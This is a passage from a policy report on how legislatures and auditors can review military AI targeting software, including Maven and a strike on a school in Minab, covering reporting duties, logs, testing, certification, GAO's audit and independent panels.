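| Unanswered question | Record that could answer it | Reported reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven recommend the school, and on what data? | Maven's log for the site | None |
| What did the approving officer see, and for how long? | The approval log and target file | None |
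| Did Claude process information about the site? | Logs from Maven and Claude | None, though Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know |
| Why did the analyst's warning not reach the target list? | The note and the database's change history | Systems that did not exchange information |
| Why did no civilian-harm specialist assess the site? | Staffing orders and the planning file | Staff cuts and decisions about the team's role |
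| Why has the Pentagon not published its findings? | Internal messages about release | A decision to wait until after the midterms |

The reasons in the last column are not among the six mechanisms. The lack of specialists may be the most important reason, because their assessment could have prevented the strike as well as left a record of it. In their July letter, published by Capitol Releases, the senators said Hegseth had cut civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands by more than 90%. The Pentagon's inspector general also reported that the administration had defunded civilian-protection programmes that Congress required, according to *Crow, Warren Demand Answers on Dismantling of Civilian Protections by Defense Department* (2026), from Jason Crow's office.

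No official appears to have said publicly that classification prevents the release of a summary. The investigation almost certainly contains secrets, such as which sensors watched the site, but the Kunduz report shows that the military can publish a redacted version. Maven's description as decision support may have kept it out of the reviews that weapons need, but no source connects the missing reviews to this strike. No one has shown that the contracts for Maven or Claude kept investigators from the logs.

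The effect of liability rules is clearer because it follows from the law. The victims' families cannot use a negligence suit against the US government to obtain Maven's log, because the foreign country exception bars claims for injuries in Iran. The two-year deadline for tort claims, which would otherwise fall on 28 February 2028, therefore does not affect them.

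## Ways to restore review and what each one reaches

Each remedy restores only part of external review. If the Pentagon had been required to report every strike on a school within two days, Congress would have had official notice of the Minab strike by 2 March 2026, but it would still not know what the Maven Smart System had recommended. Maven's log could provide that information, but access to it would not allow the victims' families to sue the US government for negligence.

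### Reports that Congress already receives

US law already requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about some operations and some decisions on autonomous weapons.

| Source of the duty | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 130f | Each sensitive military operation, mainly lethal or capture operations against specific individuals | Within 48 hours |
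| 10 U.S.C. § 484 | All offensive and significant defensive cyber operations, in one briefing | Every quarter |
| 2024 defence act | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| 2025 defence act | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 defence act, section 1061 | Any waiver of Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days |

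*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that US law requires written notice within two days for an attack on one named person, but lets a single briefing cover three months of cyber operations without specifying when any particular one was authorised.

The 48-hour duty is poorly suited to targeting software, which may propose hundreds of buildings and no named individuals. Even when the duty applies, the notice concerns the operation, so the committees may not learn that software proposed the target.

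The three duties on autonomous weapons are more useful. *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes how Congress added them one year at a time. The duty to report changes could show whether the Pentagon has updated Directive 3000.09 without announcing it. If officials signed a new version by the President's deadline of 3 September, they owed the committees a briefing by 3 October. A committee aide can ask whether the briefing took place.

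Waiver notices barely slow decisions because they come afterward, and a classified annex can protect sensitive details. But if the deputy secretary waives the senior review of a drone for six months and later extends the waiver by two years, Section 1061 does not clearly require a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues warn that old waivers may not appear in the annual reports either. They suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

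The duty may also not apply because of how officials classify a weapon, for example if they class a drone as semi-autonomous. To check for this, a committee can ask for the senior approval, waiver notice or written record of exemption for every lethal autonomous weapon in the annual report. The waiver notices have become a formality if they all cite an "urgent military need" without explaining the need.

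### The defence bills for 2027

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the 2027 defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. The text draws on the bill the committee reported on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. The House also released its own version on 8 December, and the two still differed in places, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

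The provisions on autonomous weapons and AI incidents described here come from the committees' June bills. They are not law, and negotiators often drop or rewrite committee language, so a reviewer should check the final act before relying on them.

The Senate committee's bill is the more detailed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system would also have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". An auditor could use those records to find out why software chose a building, if the law's definition of a covered system includes software that only proposes targets.

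The House committee's bill would leave more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy. If the President signed the act in December 2026, that deadline would fall about 15 months after the one he set in NSPM-11. The new policy would have to include procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. In the invented clinic case, those procedures would identify the officer who approved the strike, but perhaps not the major who lowered the threshold from 90 to 70.

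Both bills also have provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. The Senate committee wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses may be the most valuable entries. If an analyst notices that the software has flagged a clinic as a target and removes it from the list, nobody is hurt, so no family or reporter will ask about it, even though the same fault may flag another clinic the next week.

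An incident repository would barely slow operations, because people report incidents afterwards. It would create a security risk, because a database of failures would also reveal a system's weaknesses. Classification could prevent outsiders from seeing it at all unless the law gave committees and GAO access.

Staff may also hesitate to report their own mistakes. US aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not license pilots, collect voluntary reports and remove the names. A targeting unit that handles 200 proposals a week handles more than 10,000 a year. If it reports no incidents in that year, a failure in reporting is a more likely explanation than software that made no errors.

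### A proposal for notice within 72 hours

In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed a stricter duty for autonomous cyber weapons. It would apply when a system can start an offensive operation without real-time human approval and might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising its deployment, a government would have to give a legislative committee with access to secrets:

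- confirmation that internal reviewers had established who deployed the system and who was responsible for commanding it
- confirmation that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate
- a description of the intended targets and the foreseeable harm to others.

The committee would publish a redacted summary. Notice would not delay the deployment, though more people would know about a secret operation while it was under way.

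A written notice is easy to fill with empty assurances, so the committee could also hold a closed session to question the technical staff who carried out the internal review. Repeating a false account under questioning is harder than writing one down. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight. They also cite a 1984 argument by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz that legislators prefer waiting for complaints to looking for problems. A dated notice might help because it gives legislators something specific to respond to.

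Questioning the staff is becoming more important as written reports get quicker to produce. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael on using AI to draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The report may improve if staff spend some of the time they save checking the figures. If they don't, a committee could receive a fluent report that nobody at the Pentagon can explain. The committee could probably discover this by asking the report's nominal author where one figure came from.

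The duty begins once the government has determined internally that a commander is responsible for the deployment. Malik and colleagues admit that an executive can therefore avoid the duty by never making that determination. They propose attaching the duty to the authorisation of a qualifying deployment instead, whether or not anyone makes a finding afterwards.

This is an improvement, because someone would have to authorise a deployment, but officials would still decide which deployments qualify. They could describe an operation as defensive, or conclude that it would not affect civilian infrastructure. Targeting software would also fall outside the duty if an officer approved each strike, even if the officer spent only 20 seconds on each one.

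The historical evidence for the proposal is thin. Malik and colleagues apply it to three cyber operations, but only Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, came from countries with independent legislatures. The other two, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, are attributed to Russia and China.

### Cleared auditors and preserved logs

Once notified, a reviewer knows there is something to examine. An auditor with a security clearance can then examine it without making anything public, and a small sample may be enough. Suppose that 15% of the buildings an army approved as targets last month were civilian, and an auditor picks 20 approvals at random. The chance that all 20 were military is 0.85^20, or about 4%, so the auditor has about a 96% chance of drawing at least one mistake. Whether the auditor can recognise it will depend on what is in the file.

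The auditor has to choose the files. If the unit selects 20 "representative" cases, the calculation no longer holds and the audit may be a formality. An audit can also fail if the contract gives no right of access to the supplier's records, or if the supplier never gave the Pentagon its training data.

Auditors also need the army to have kept the right records. For software that proposes targets, these include:

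- the inputs and the exact version of the model
- the score, and the threshold in force at the time
- every change of threshold, with its author, date and reason
- what the approving officer could see, for how long, and what the officer decided.

Keeping these records takes storage and some engineering work, but software can create most of them automatically without delaying anyone. The records would make a leak more damaging, because one stolen archive could reveal where the army was looking and what its sensors detected. Encryption would reduce the risk from theft, and a copy held outside the unit would reduce the risk that the unit deletes records to avoid scrutiny.

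The simplest way to check a log is to choose one strike and ask an engineer to reproduce its score. If the log contains a score of 74 but not the images or model that produced it, the engineer cannot reproduce the score and the log is of little use. A recorded reason can also say too little, so an auditor who finds "operational requirement" beside every change of threshold should ask the people who made the changes what they meant.

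### Independent testing

Unlike logs, which record mistakes after they happen, tests can find them before anyone uses the system. The Pentagon's operational testing office is part of the department but separate from the services that buy weapons. The Senate committee's bill would make the office responsible for checking whether covered systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

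The office may not have the money or the people to do this. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports, and Hegseth had already halved its staff. Congress decides the final budget. The negotiated bill released by the U.S. House of Representatives has sections on the office's deputy directors, a repository for testing and regional test hubs. These could help, but the office would still need people to design difficult tests.

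Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act already requires a separate set of assessments. A team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer must develop a standard way to assess AI models by 1 June 2027 and assess the department's major AI systems by 1 January 2028. It must also brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching certain milestones. But developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon could adopt and replace several before the assessments are due.

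The number of users is another limit, because a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A program that 200 analysts use to propose targets would not qualify, even though a widely used chatbot for drafting memos would. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A threshold based on possible harm would be harder to apply but would cover more of the systems that matter.

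Testing takes time, so it suits decisions to buy a system or change its settings better than decisions about a single strike. Even for those slower decisions, an army facing a new kind of attack may reasonably field software after a short test and continue testing it in use. A reviewer should worry if the testers used only the supplier's data, if the tested version is not the one in use, or if a long series of tests has never led anyone to change or reject anything.

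### Certification before a contract

A government can require a supplier to pass an independent test before awarding it a contract. The Pentagon already does something like this for computer security. In November 2025 it began phasing in a rule that requires suppliers handling certain sensitive information to have a particular security status before they can win a contract. Some suppliers can assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor.

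Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act extends this approach to the security of AI systems. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework covering dangers such as tampering with training data, and to apply it to contractors. The Pentagon must weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI down. But a security certificate does not show that the software is accurate, because a secure program can still misidentify a clinic as a command post.

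A certificate of accuracy would have to state the settings it covers. In the clinic case, suppose that two of the 40 buildings scoring above 90 are civilian, an error rate of 5%, and that lowering the threshold to 70 expands the list to 200 buildings, of which 30 are civilian, or 15%. A certificate based on the higher threshold would understate the new error rate by two-thirds. If the certificate were valid only at thresholds of 90 or above, the major would need a new test before lowering the threshold to 70, and requesting that test would alert reviewers to the change.

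Certification could delay a purchase by weeks, and repeating it for every new version of a model could leave troops with outdated software. One compromise would be a full test at the start and a shorter one after each update. Certification would also be easy to bypass if it did not cover models that the military gets through an integrator. A certificate is a formality if the supplier wrote its own test or if the certificate is older than the model.

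### What GAO found about internal review

Leaving review to the Pentagon's own staff would cause less delay and expose less secret information. The best recent evidence of how well this works is an October 2026 GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked in 2024 for a review of how the Pentagon carried out its guidance on "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy. The guidance includes ethical principles from 2020, six general tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work.

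GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes others that processed surveillance or helped with tactical decisions.

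| Subject | What the ten respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Project requirements that matched the six tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |

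Nearly every organisation had a body to oversee AI, at least on paper, but three officials could not say whether anyone would keep monitoring their project. This may be partly because some projects were at an early stage. The ten projects are fewer than 3% of the 378 that Pentagon officials had counted by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that its results do not represent the whole department.

The findings about the central staff do not depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon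 Responsible AI* (2026).

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had not made the changes by 22 October. GAO's earlier recommendations on the Pentagon's AI workforce were still open in May 2026, so GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

The audit showed how internal review can weaken while every rule stays in place. Officials left seven posts empty and stopped holding meetings, and neither step required a waiver, a public notice or a vote in Congress. The audit did not find that any of the ten projects was unsafe.

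The division also has two jobs that can conflict. Officials told GAO that it was supposed to speed up AI adoption through testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy barriers. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the chief AI officer, who oversees the division, from the deputy secretary's authority to that of the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is developing technology. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy redefined responsible AI to include using models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military uses, so staff could now follow the department's definition and still check less than before.

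Secrecy obstructed even the Pentagon's own reviewers. In the survey, the Marine Corps said tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

Internal reviewers are still worth having because they can act before a system is used, and they write many of the records that outsiders later read. A committee that relies on them should ask how many reviewer posts are filled, when the reviewers last met and which projects they have delayed or changed. It should ask before the next audit, since GAO published this one 14 months after its survey closed.

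### Narrower exemptions

Better evidence helps only if the reviewer has the authority to use it. Where a rule exempts the military entirely, a legislature can narrow the exemption by applying the rule to the military and letting officials waive it on the record, for a stated reason and a limited time.

Ending the Pentagon's exemption from the federal inventory of AI uses would be a good first step. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies, it could review inventories from only 11, because the Pentagon did not have to submit one. The Pentagon has since counted at least 378 uses, so compiling a list for GAO and the defence committees should not take much more work. The public could see the totals for each type of task, while the details stayed secret.

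Officials could still hide a targeting tool under an entry such as "data analysis support". A reviewer can test the inventory by checking whether it includes systems known from contracts or press reports. If officials renew every waiver each year in the same words, the waivers probably amount to a blanket exemption again.

Legislatures may also need to change the laws that govern their own committees. Malik and colleagues examined whether oversight bodies in six democracies could lawfully receive notice of a particular cyber operation in progress.

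| Country | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| United States | The intelligence committees can receive notice of covert action, but military cyber operations go to the defence committees in quarterly briefings |
| Britain | The committee can generally examine an operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is over |
| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
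| France | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany | The committee oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | The defence committee has no legal right to secret operational briefings |

They conclude from their own reading of the statutes that only the US intelligence committees could receive such a notice today, and only for some operations. Three runs of a language model gave the same overall result, but their answers about which committees can compel evidence were inconsistent.

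Malik and colleagues recommend Canada's narrower exclusion as a model. A Canadian minister can stop the country's national security committee from reviewing a current activity if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the bar when the activity ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start, so that someone outside the executive knows about the operation even while the review is on hold.

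This protects an operation in progress but delays the review. It works less well for targeting software that runs throughout a war, because a minister could treat years of use as one continuing activity. A law based on the Canadian model should therefore also set a date, such as six months after the notice, when the review can begin even if the software is still in use.

### Independent review panels

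A legislature could instead create a panel of outside experts with security clearances. The Dutch board and the US surveillance court already approve some secret intelligence work in advance. A panel for targeting software could approve a range of thresholds before a campaign, such as 85 to 95, and let commanders choose within it, rather than approve each strike. A major who wanted a threshold of 70 would have to ask the panel, or in an emergency could act first and report within 48 hours.

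The delay would be small compared with the months needed to buy and field the software, but it could matter if the enemy changed its behaviour overnight. A few more people would know the thresholds. The panel would still depend on what officials told it, so a vague justification could defeat its review unless it could inspect the logs and question engineers. Officials may withdraw weak requests, so a low rate of refusals would not prove that the panel was a formality. It would be more worrying if the panel never asked for a change.

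Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee in the 2026 defence act. The committee must prepare policies for advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but its members are senior Pentagon officials. It has to meet only once every three months, and the act provides no dedicated staff or budget. By the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, although the act did not require the Pentagon to announce it.

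Even a panel with independent members may not last. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes from outside the agencies that run them. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to open new investigations. A panel for military AI would need protection against this, such as a rule that GAO takes over unfinished reviews whenever the panel lacks a quorum.
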